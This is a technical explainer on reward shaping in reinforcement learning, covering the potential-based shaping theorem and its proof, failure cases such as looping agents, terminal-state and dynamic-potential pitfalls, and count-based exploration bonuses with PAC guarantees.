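# Reward shaping beyond potential functions: intrinsic motivation and learned rewards in reinforcement learning

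## Shaping rewards and the potential-based guarantee

Reward shaping adds a second reward to guide a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The task's designer chooses a reward that defines success, but this reward often comes late. A robot might earn 1 for reaching its charging station and 0 for everything before that. If it starts by moving at random, it can take a very long time to earn its first 1. Shaping might give it a small bonus for each metre of progress in the meantime. The designer counts only the original reward when judging the result.

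The agent maximises the sum of the task reward and the shaping bonus without distinguishing between them, so a bonus for progress can be worth more than reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping that never has this effect. It uses a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state of the task. The bonus for a step is the slightly discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Researchers still judge other kinds of shaping against this theorem, but many of the extra rewards in use are not potential-based. Intrinsic motivation methods reward the agent for novelty, surprise or learning. Gradient-based methods learn the extra reward, adjusting it to improve the agent's performance on the task.

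### Tasks, policies and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s' | s, a) of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a, s') for each such transition. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

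The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now is worth about 0.35. An optimal policy maximizes expected return.

The value function V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s and then follows π. V* and Q* are these functions for an optimal policy. An agent with Q* could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q* value in each state, and many learning algorithms estimate Q* from experience.

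Shaping leaves the states, actions, probabilities and discount factor alone and changes only the reward:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s')

The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward (also called the extrinsic, objective or environment reward) and F is the shaping reward, but it is evaluated on R alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates two questions: whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one, and whether the shaped problem is easier to learn. There are good theoretical answers to the first question but only scattered ones to the second. Both questions assume that F is added to a task reward. When developers train a language model on a learned model of human preferences, the learned reward replaces the task reward, so there is no original optimum to preserve unless someone specifies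 how the two rewards are related.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of shaping involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa, an algorithm that revises its estimates of Q after every step, to train an agent to balance the bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half, so it gained reward with every lap.

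Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a handful of states, where each step has a reward of −1 and the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this loop forever earns more than any finite reward at the goal.

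Discounting limits what a loop can earn, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose that state A leads to B, and that from B the agent may either end the run at a goal G, for a task reward of 1, or return to A. Let γ be 0.9. The best policy from A is obviously to go to B and finish, for a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now add a bonus of 0.5 for every step from A to B, on the reasonable grounds that B is closer to the goal. Finishing earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. An agent that goes back and forth for ever collects the bonus on every second step, and its return is

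0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

So the optimal policy in the shaped problem never reaches the goal. Looping beats finishing only if the bonus exceeds about 0.21, so a designer who had chosen 0.1 would have noticed nothing wrong.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) analyses the general case of a bonus that rewards every increase in a potential and ignores every decrease. Around any closed loop on which the potential varies, such a bonus adds up to half the total of all the increases and decreases, which is always more than zero. The paper's tasks are small grid mazes with the start and goal in opposite corners, where moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, including turns. With γ = 0.99 and a potential based on straight-line distance, repeating this loop is worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as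 reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with a bonus of this type, using the common policy-learning algorithm PPO, learned the task. This is consistent with the calculation, but it does not show how often such bonuses fail elsewhere, because the mazes were small and every agent used the same algorithm.

An endless loop is the extreme case of a bonus distorting an agent's behavior. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that a bonus for every step can make a longer run more attractive than a short one, or make it worthwhile to delay finishing. A bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate this way, but it may still change which of two routes is better.

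### The theorem and why it works

The obvious repair is to charge for steps backwards as well as pay for steps forwards. Ng and colleagues made this exact. A shaping reward is potential-based if there is a function Φ of the state such that, for every transition,

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential in potential-based shaping is like height. A walker who is paid for every metre of ascent and charged the same for every metre of descent gains nothing by going round in circles. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) formalised this comparison in *Calculus on MDPs*, showing that potential-based shaping is a discounted version of a gradient, the same kind of mathematical object as the force of gravity.

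In the example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0. The step from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The step from B back to A gives −0.5, and the step from B to G gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One loop from A to B and back has a discounted return of 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Going from A through B to G has a discounted return of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

| Policy, starting from A | Task reward only | Bonus of 0.5 for A→B | Potential-based shaping |
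|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Go round once, then finish | 0.73 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| Go round for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

Under the plain bonus, every extra lap raises the return. With the potential, every entry matches the task reward exactly, but only because Φ is 0 at the starting state. From B, every policy's return drops by Φ(B) = 0.5, so finishing earns 0.5 instead of 1 and looping forever earns −0.5 instead of 0.

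The proof that this always happens takes a few lines. Along any run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted shaping rewards of the first T steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only the two ends survive:

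γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero as the run continues. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it does not choose its starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This also holds when the environment is random, because the intermediate potentials cancel on every run and therefore in the average over runs.

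The same reasoning from any state shows that V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) and Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy π, where the prime marks the shaped problem. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The difference in return between any two policies doesn't change either, and Klassen concludes that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. For example, an agent that falls 0.05 short of the best return in the shaped problem also falls 0.05 short in the original.

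It is easy to drop the γ in front of Φ(s'), but without it the loop in the example earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05 per lap instead of nothing, or 0.26 in total if it continues forever. This is harmless when the goal is worth 1, but if the goal is worth only 0.1, finishing earns a total of 0.14 and the agent will loop instead. It is also easy to forget that Φ has to be bounded. Jenner and colleagues note that a potential that grows without limit may leave a remainder in the limit of the sum, and then the total can depend on the route. For runs that end, the potential should be zero in terminal states, as Φ(G) is here.

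Bahrpeyma warns against concluding from this that the individual shaping rewards are zero. In the example, the agent earns 0.45 as soon as it steps from A to B, long before it knows about the goal, and loses that amount later. Shaping is meant to provide this early signal, and a good potential puts it in the right places. Ng and colleagues advised approximating V*, the value of each state under optimal play. In the example, V*(A) is 0.9 and V*(B) is 1. With these values as the potential, both steps on the way to the goal earn a total reward of exactly 0 and the step back from B to A earns −0.19, so the agent no longer has to look ahead.

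### What the necessity half claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people often remember as stronger than it is. For any set of states, set of actions, discount factor and shaping reward F that is not potential-based, there exist some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that relies on the theorem, restates it in this form. Because the transition probabilities and task reward are chosen after F, the theorem does not show that F would change the optimal policy in the designer's own environment.

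In the two-state example, a bonus of 0.1 for each step from A to B is not potential-based, but it is harmless when the goal is worth 1, because finishing earns 1.0 and looping forever earns 0.53. If the adversary changes only the value of the goal, lowering it to 0.4, the same bonus makes looping optimal. Finishing still earns more task reward, 0.36 against 0, but with the bonus included it earns 0.46, while looping still earns 0.53.

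Why must every other form have such a weak spot? Jenner and colleagues give an argument that is almost as short as the telescoping sum. Suppose that F preserves the optimal policies whatever the task reward is. Then it does so when the task reward is zero everywhere. With no reward at all, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. That can only be true if F yields the same total from a given state no matter what the agent does. And since the environment might be one that makes any particular path certain, the totals must agree for each single path and not just on average. Write this common total from state s as −Φ(s). Taking one step and then carrying on gives

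−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s')

which is the potential form with its terms in a different order. A shaping reward that is safe everywhere turns out to have been a potential difference all along.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explicitly construct an environment in which shaping makes the worse action look better. Their setting is more general, because the state also includes what the agent has experienced so far. They take a transition on which F differs from the potential form by some amount Δ, and arrange the task so that the better of two actions leads by Δ/2. Shaping shifts the comparison by Δ in favor of the worse action, which then leads by Δ/2. This construction works for any nonzero Δ, however small.

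The original proof lets the adversary choose any transition probabilities, including ones that teleport the agent across a maze, which seems too permissive. Jenner and colleagues let the designer rule out certain transitions beforehand, as in a grid where the agent moves only between adjacent cells but the position of the walls is unknown. Even with this knowledge, potential-based shaping is still the only additive form that is always safe, as long as the remaining possibilities include environments in which the agent can choose between the different next states open to it.

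When the task is known, potential-based shaping is not the only option. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes of reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and potential-based shaping is only part of that set. Ng and colleagues had allowed for this in their abstract, where they say that other transformations may fail "unless further assumptions are made". Later researchers have used such assumptions to correct intrinsic rewards so that they preserve the optimal policies. The necessity half of the guarantee is best read as requiring designers to analyse the environment if they use a shaping reward that isn't potential-based.

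### Kinds of guarantee

Proofs about the final policy vary considerably in strength for shaping rewards outside the potential form. Bahrpeyma ranks methods by the strongest property that has held up, which is not always the one first claimed. For example, a 2015 scheme for turning arbitrary advice into potentials was presented with a proof of policy invariance, but later work showed the proof was wrong, and the scheme is now in his lowest class. Slightly different categories are more useful for intrinsic and learned rewards: policy invariance, recovery in the limit, approximate optimality, convergence to a local optimum of task return, and no guarantee.

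Policy invariance means that the shaped and original problems have the same optimal policies. It holds throughout training and for shaping rewards of any size, so multiplying Φ by a thousand leaves the optimal policies unchanged, though it may affect the speed of learning.

With recovery in the limit, the shaping may distort behaviour for a while, but its influence vanishes and the original optimum returns. Suppose the bonus for stepping from A to B shrinks a little each time the agent takes the step. While the bonus stays above 0.21, the agent has reason to loop. Below that, finishing is best again, even though some bonus remains. A proof that covers all tasks cannot rely on such a margin, because in some tasks the best policy is barely better than the alternatives, so the influence must vanish completely. The guarantee also does not specify how long recovery takes. An agent trained for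 a fixed number of steps may never leave the distorted phase.

Approximate optimality means that the final policy's task return is within some ε of the best possible. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on ε and on the task. In the example, one needless lap before finishing reduces the return by 0.17, so a bound of 0.2 permits it and a bound of 0.1 rules it out. Some results of this type allow ε to be arbitrarily small, given enough training. Lidayan and colleagues give one for a class of rewards that depend on the agent's history.

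Methods that learn the shaping reward by gradient ascent usually aim instead for convergence to a local optimum of task return. The learner adjusts the reward's parameters until no small change improves the agent's performance on the task. This can guarantee very little, even though the learner optimizes task return directly. Suppose that the parameter is the size of the bonus in the example and that the agent always finds the best policy for whatever bonus it faces. The task return is then 0.9 for every bonus below 0.21 and 0 for every bonus above it. If the learner starts with a bonus of 0.5, the gradient is zero, so it has already converged with a task return of 0.

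Finally, some methods have no guarantee and rest on experiments. Bahrpeyma distinguishes those that use measured task performance to select or suppress the shaping from those without any such check. This distinction is useful because such a check can catch a bad bonus even where no theorem rules it out. A method without a proof does not necessarily fail, however; the bonus of 0.1 had no guarantee and did no harm.

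These results all concern an idealised problem and its solutions, and a training run can depart from that ideal in ways that no theorem about the reward covers. *TACO* (2026), which presents a method for training language-model agents to use tools, openly acknowledges this. The method rewards an intermediate step by the change in an estimate of how good the agent's position is, which is exactly a potential difference when γ = 1. But it also normalises rewards across groups of attempts, which the theorem does not allow for, and the estimate only approximates the true value of a state. The paper therefore cites Ng and colleagues' result to justify the form of the reward, but does not claim invariance for the whole system.

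## What potential-based shaping does not provide

Ng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but not that the agent learns any faster. Any bounded function of the state can serve as a potential, including one that rewards moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the designer of the charging robot mistakenly sets Φ to the robot's distance from the charger instead of minus that distance. The shaping then penalises the robot for approaching the charger and rewards it for moving away. The optimal policy is still to go and charge, because the shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, but a robot that learns by trial and error may take far longer to learn it.

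### Shaping as a head start

Q-learning, one of the standard learning algorithms, shows exactly what a potential does to learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step it moves one estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state:

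Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two tabular learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ is the shaping potential. If both go through the same experiences, each update changes corresponding entries in their tables by the same amount.

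The proof is by induction. Suppose the changes so far have been equal, and write them as Δ(s, a). For the shaped learner, the bracket in the update rule is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The other learner has no shaping reward, but its table already contains the potentials. Its estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s') whichever action is best there, which adds γΦ(s') to the target. Its old estimate is higher by Φ(s), which lowers the value in the bracket by Φ(s). The bracket is therefore the same for both learners, so their next changes are equal too.

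In the two-state example, with Φ(B) = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the shaped learner receives a reward of 0.45 for stepping from A to B, which raises its estimate for A from 0 to 0.225. The unshaped learner receives no reward for this step, but its initial estimate for B is 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45, so its estimate for A also rises from 0 to 0.225. When they reach the goal, the shaped learner's estimate for B rises from 0 to 0.25 and the unshaped learner's rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

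The two Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent that chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values therefore behaves identically with either table. This includes agents that use the usual rules, such as ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value except for an occasional random one. The equivalence also requires a fixed potential and a separate table entry for each state and action. Wiewiora extended it to Sarsa and related algorithms, but not to neural networks.

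Under these conditions, a potential is a prior, the designer's initial guess of each state's value, which experience then overwrites. With α = 0.1, an entry's own starting value has a weight of less than 10% after 22 updates. A fixed potential can therefore steer early exploration, but it gives the agent no lasting incentive.

A potential can therefore also do harm in the same way as poor initial value estimates. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, finding the goal even once may take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low. Optimistic estimates make this time polynomial in deterministic environments, because the estimated value of each action falls after the agent tries it, which leads the agent to try untested actions.

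A potential can also help in ways other than guiding exploration. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) studied learners that had no control over the behaviour they learned from, and attributed the remaining benefit to value estimates spreading faster from state to state. When the estimates are computed from features of the state instead of stored in a table, shaping also changes how fast they converge. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), convergence is faster when shaping turns the solution towards directions in which the features vary more.

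### Where a run ends

If an episode ends after T steps, its discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering g₁ earns no task reward and entering g₂ earns 100, so the agent should choose g₂. The potential is 1000 at g₁, 10 at g₂ and 0 in the state before them. With shaping, entering g₁ gives a total reward of 1000γ, while entering g₂ gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers g₁ whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically every discount factor in use does.

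In his doctoral thesis, Grześ suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final step. This leaves the problem in place, because the agent's return then includes the potential of the second-to-last state. Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves it, because the shaping reward on the last step then subtracts the remaining potential. Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential is harmless without discounting, but with discounting its effect on the return depends on how soon the run ends.

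Many training programs also cut off a run after a fixed number of steps. For the sum to balance, the potential has to be zero in whatever state the agent occupies at the cutoff, even though the same state keeps its normal potential when a run passes through it. This is easy to miss because nothing about the state marks it as final. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) treats the bias from such limited horizons as an additional difficulty in using the method.

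### Potentials that change during training

Designers seldom know a good potential in advance, so many methods learn one while the agent trains. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this can be safe. They add the time of arrival to the potential:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived at s and t' is when it arrived at s'. The shaping reward then uses the same potential value when the agent enters a state and when it leaves, even if the potential function has changed in between, so the sum still telescopes. However, the equivalence with initial Q-values no longer holds, because an initial Q-table cannot include later changes to the potential.

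Some researchers had assumed that an agent cannot converge until its potential function does. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time they entered a cell. Another received a random potential between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to draw them away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, both groups learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than agents without shaping. Potential-based shaping can therefore preserve the optimal policy while slowing learning.

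The proof depends on pairing the right potentials, and this pairing can break when an agent trains repeatedly on stored past transitions from a replay buffer, as many deep learning agents do. Suppose that Φ(B) was 0.2 when the agent made the transitions in the two-state example and has since risen to 0.5. If the program updates the potential added on arrival but not the one subtracted on departure, entering B gives a reward of 0.45 and leaving it for A gives only −0.2. Each loop now gives 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and looping forever gives 1.42. Finishing gives 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.17, so the agent again does better by looping, as in the bicycle example. Leaving all the stored rewards unchanged doesn't reliably avoid this, because the learner may combine a recent entry into B, recorded at 0.45, with an old exit, recorded at −0.2.

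Bahrpeyma distinguishes this mismatch from recomputing both potentials in every stored transition with the current Φ. Recomputing both gives ordinary fixed-potential shaping, which is safe until Φ changes again. Each change in Φ also changes the Q-values the agent is trying to learn. The optimal policies stay the same, but Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not establish that a neural network will keep up with the changing values.

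*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to improve the potential throughout training, and cites Devlin and Kudenko's result to support the method's safety. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the published description which kind of recomputation the method uses, so he leaves its guarantee unverified.

### A constant that should not matter

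Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can determine whether an agent learns at all. In theory, the constant should make no difference, because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

The reason lies in the first few updates. If every entry in the table starts at Q₀, the first update in a state raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The agent repeats actions whose reward is above this threshold, because they look better than untried ones, and avoids those below it. Suppose Q₀ is 0, the task reward is −1 per step, and the shaping rewards are all smaller than 1. Every step then falls below the threshold, even those in the right direction, so the agent learns to avoid whatever it has just tried.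 To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which changes the reward for every ordinary step by b. They choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual task reward per step, so that steps that make progress are above the threshold and the rest are below it.

The test used Q-learning on a square grid, with a potential based on the true distance to the goal and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal carried a reward, the agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift b matched the formula. With every other shift tested, their performance did not improve, even though the potential correctly indicated the way to the goal.

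With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift was again the only one that let any agents reach the optimal policy in time, but some of the five runs never converged. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the formula lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 20. Because the potential must be zero when an episode ends, this adds 20 to the reward for any final step, including one that ends the episode by reaching the time limit. Some agents got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

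Müller and Kudenko also tested shaping with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, running each setting ten times. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step for up to 500 steps. Agents learned faster with shifts of zero or below than with no shaping, but barely learned with positive shifts. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent receives −1 per step. Agents solved this task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. Both tasks are small, and matching the starting values is less exact with a network because its estimates for unvisited states drift during training. Still, the choice of shift made a large difference to learning, even though it doesn't change the optimal policies.

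Discounting causes a related problem when a potential varies smoothly. If Φ(s) is positive, a step that raises the potential by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 50, the agent loses reward for any increase in potential smaller than about 0.51. Later shaping rewards offset this loss, but an agent that has just started learning cannot predict them.

### A running humanoid

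In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two kinds of shaping on a much harder problem. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. The baseline reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and staying within physical limits. They added three common shaping terms, which rewarded an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres, and well-aligned, symmetrical legs. In one condition the robot received these terms directly at every step, and in another it received only their changes, because the terms served as potentials.

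Across ten training runs per condition, all three groups performed similarly on the baseline reward. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but its main advantage was consistency. Its final variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping. Direct shaping affected the final behaviour more. Robots trained with it ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested value, while those trained with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639 metres.

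Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, and performance changed little when the terms were potentials. When the terms were added directly to the reward, large weights made the robot sacrifice running for the shaping reward, especially the reward for staying upright, since running involves leaning and swaying. Engineers who spend much of their time tuning such weights may value this lower sensitivity of potentials more than faster early learning.

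However, the experiment did not use the exact form that the theorem requires. Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues computed the shaping reward as Φ(s') − Φ(s) while the learning algorithm kept a discount factor of 0.99. This equals correct potential-based shaping plus a direct bonus of 0.01Φ(s') at every step. The potential-based robots therefore still had an incentive to hold the suggested posture, at about 1% of the strength of a direct term with the same weight. The weakness of this incentive plausibly explains why even a tenfold weight did little damage. The result therefore shows robustness in practice but does not demonstrate policy invariance.

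### When shaping speeds learning

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) offer an explanation of why some shaping rewards help. They define the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it receives accurate feedback on the first. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if looking H steps ahead is enough to identify the best first action in every state the optimal policy visits. The advantage of the best course of action over the alternatives must also be large enough, relative to the randomness in the rewards, to be detected in a reasonable number of trials.

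They built a simple algorithm around this idea. From a given state, the agent tries every sequence of H actions often enough to find the best one, fixes that sequence's first action and moves on to the next state. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 sequences to compare at a horizon of 1 and about a million at a horizon of 10. The number of trials grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the number of states in the task, because the agent needs to learn only the region that good policies visit.

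On this account, shaping helps when it shortens the horizon. With V* as the potential, the horizon is 1, because the shaped reward for a single step separates the best actions from the rest. A misleading potential gives equally prompt but inaccurate feedback, so it does not shorten the horizon. Laud and DeJong found that ordinary Q-learning also benefited from shorter horizons, and Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed the prediction on a grid with random outcomes and a two-legged walking task. However, the definition is hard to use in advance because checking it requires knowing the optimal policy.

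Later work has refined the idea. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) introduces a related measure that accurately captured how much shaping changed the amount of training experience two practical algorithms needed. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) proves that a good estimate of state values can reduce how much of a task an agent has to explore, for example by ruling out half of a maze. The proof is for an algorithm modified to use the estimate when setting its exploration bonuses, so it does not apply to every agent that receives a shaping reward.

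Delay may not be the main obstacle in every task. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a simple learner that adjusts a sequence of actions to reach a target. Learning is exponentially fast when the learner typically ends up near the target, but the signal from a narrowly placed reward becomes exponentially weak when it ends up far away. If this carries over to more complex agents, it matters more that a potential gives useful guidance far from the goal than that each reward arrives soon.

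### What a function of the state leaves out

Even a well-chosen fixed potential Φ(s) cannot express novelty, because it gives the charging robot the same reward for entering a room from the corridor on its thousandth visit as on its first. A potential that falls as the room becomes familiar gives a larger reward for early visits, but the pairing rule cancels that reward when the robot leaves. Suppose γ is 0.9, the corridor has a potential of 0 and a new room has a potential of 1. Entering the room gives a reward of 0.9, and leaving on the next step gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the total is zero. The robot gets early encouragement to enter the room, but the detour is worth no more in total than it was without shaping. An exploration bonus is meant to make the detour worth taking, and Bahrpeyma notes that such bonuses do not naturally have the potential-based form.

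Rewards for learning run into a similar difficulty. Two robots may stand in front of the same door when one of them knows how to open it and the other doesn't. Only the second robot would learn something by trying the handle, but a potential that depends just on the state is the same for both. To distinguish them, the potential would also have to depend on what each robot knows.

Finally, policy invariance is defined by the optimal policy, which a bounded agent may never find. A potential can help such an agent, for instance by indicating which states at the edge of a planner's short lookahead are promising, but it cannot change which policy has the higher return. Suppose the shortest route to the charger runs through a narrow passage where the robot, with its limited training, keeps getting stuck. A lasting penalty on the passage would send the robot the long way round and earn it more task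 reward. A potential cannot make the long route optimal, because potential-based shaping leaves the shortest route optimal.

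## Exploration bonuses from visit counts

The simplest way to reward novelty is to count. The agent records n(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and adds a bonus to the task reward:

F(s, a) = β / √n(s, a)

The constant β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first try, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The charging robot keeps this bonus when it leaves a new room, so Ng and colleagues' theorem does not apply, and any guarantee about the final policy requires a different proof.

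### Optimism under uncertainty

Consider a task with one state and two actions, usually pictured as a slot machine with two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 1.0 and arm B always gives 0.8, but the agent doesn't know this. It tries each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher score. An arm's score is its average reward so far plus 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm.

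After four pulls of B, its score is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the agent returns to it once 12 pulls of A have brought A's score below that. After 16 pulls of B, its score is 1.05, and the agent must have pulled A more than 400 times before it tries B again. After 25 pulls, B's score is 1.0. A's score is always above 1.0, so the agent never pulls B again. The agent therefore loses a total of 25 × 0.2 = 5 in reward by exploring, no matter how long it plays.

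If a fixed bonus of 0.3 for pulling B replaces the count bonus, B's score is 1.1 and A's is 1.0, so the agent always prefers B and loses 0.2 on every pull, or 200 over 1,000 pulls. The fixed bonus is less than a third of the count bonus on the first pull, but it causes a far greater loss. Neither bonus is potential-based, but the count bonus is safe here because it decays.

If the arms' average rewards differ by g, the agent pulls the worse arm about (β/g)² times, losing about β²/g reward in total. With β = 1, a gap of 0.01 leads to about 10,000 pulls of the worse arm and a total lost reward of about 100. Nearly equal arms take the longest to tell apart, so theorists usually count only the mistakes that lose more than some tolerance ε.

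When payoffs are random, the square root matters because the error in the average of n payoffs typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average within 0.136 of the true mean after 100 pulls, with 95% confidence, and within 0.068 after 400. Adding such a margin to the average gives each arm a score equal to the highest mean payoff that is still plausible given the data. Researchers call pulling the arm with the highest score optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent loses nothing if that arm is as good as its score. If its payoffs come in lower, the score falls and the agent switches to another arm. Underestimates don't get corrected this way, because the agent stops pulling an arm it underrates and gets no further evidence about it.

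### A guarantee for tasks with many states

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, carried this idea over from slot machines to full MDPs. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB, keeps a count for every state and action, the average reward R̂ it has received there, and the fraction of times T̂ that each next state followed. It begins by giving every untried action the highest value possible, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step it solves

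Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s' | s, a) max Q̃(s', a') + β/√n(s, a)

where the sum runs over next states s', and then takes the action with the highest Q̃. Once it has tried an action m times in a state, it ignores any further data from that pair and the count stops at m.

The planning equation includes the bonus, so the bonus also raises the values of earlier states that lead to the rewarded one. If the agent has rarely used a door at the far end of a building, the bonus for using it raises the value of every step towards it, and the agent can plan a route there. An ε-greedy agent would have to reach the door through a lucky series of random moves.

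Strehl and Littman proved that MBIE-EB is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in Markov decision processes). This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal from its current state on all but a polynomial number of steps, where the polynomial is in the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

The proof first shows that if β = √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2) / (1 − γ), then with high probability Q̃ is optimistic, meaning it never falls below the true Q*. A state-action pair is known once the agent has tried it m times, which is enough to estimate its reward and transitions accurately. If the agent's current plan has a real chance of soon reaching an unknown pair, the agent may behave badly, but only for a limited number of steps, because there are at most |S||A|m visits to unknown pairs. Otherwise the agent stays where its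 model is accurate, so it earns about as much as the model predicts. That prediction is at least V* because the model is optimistic, so the plan is close to optimal.

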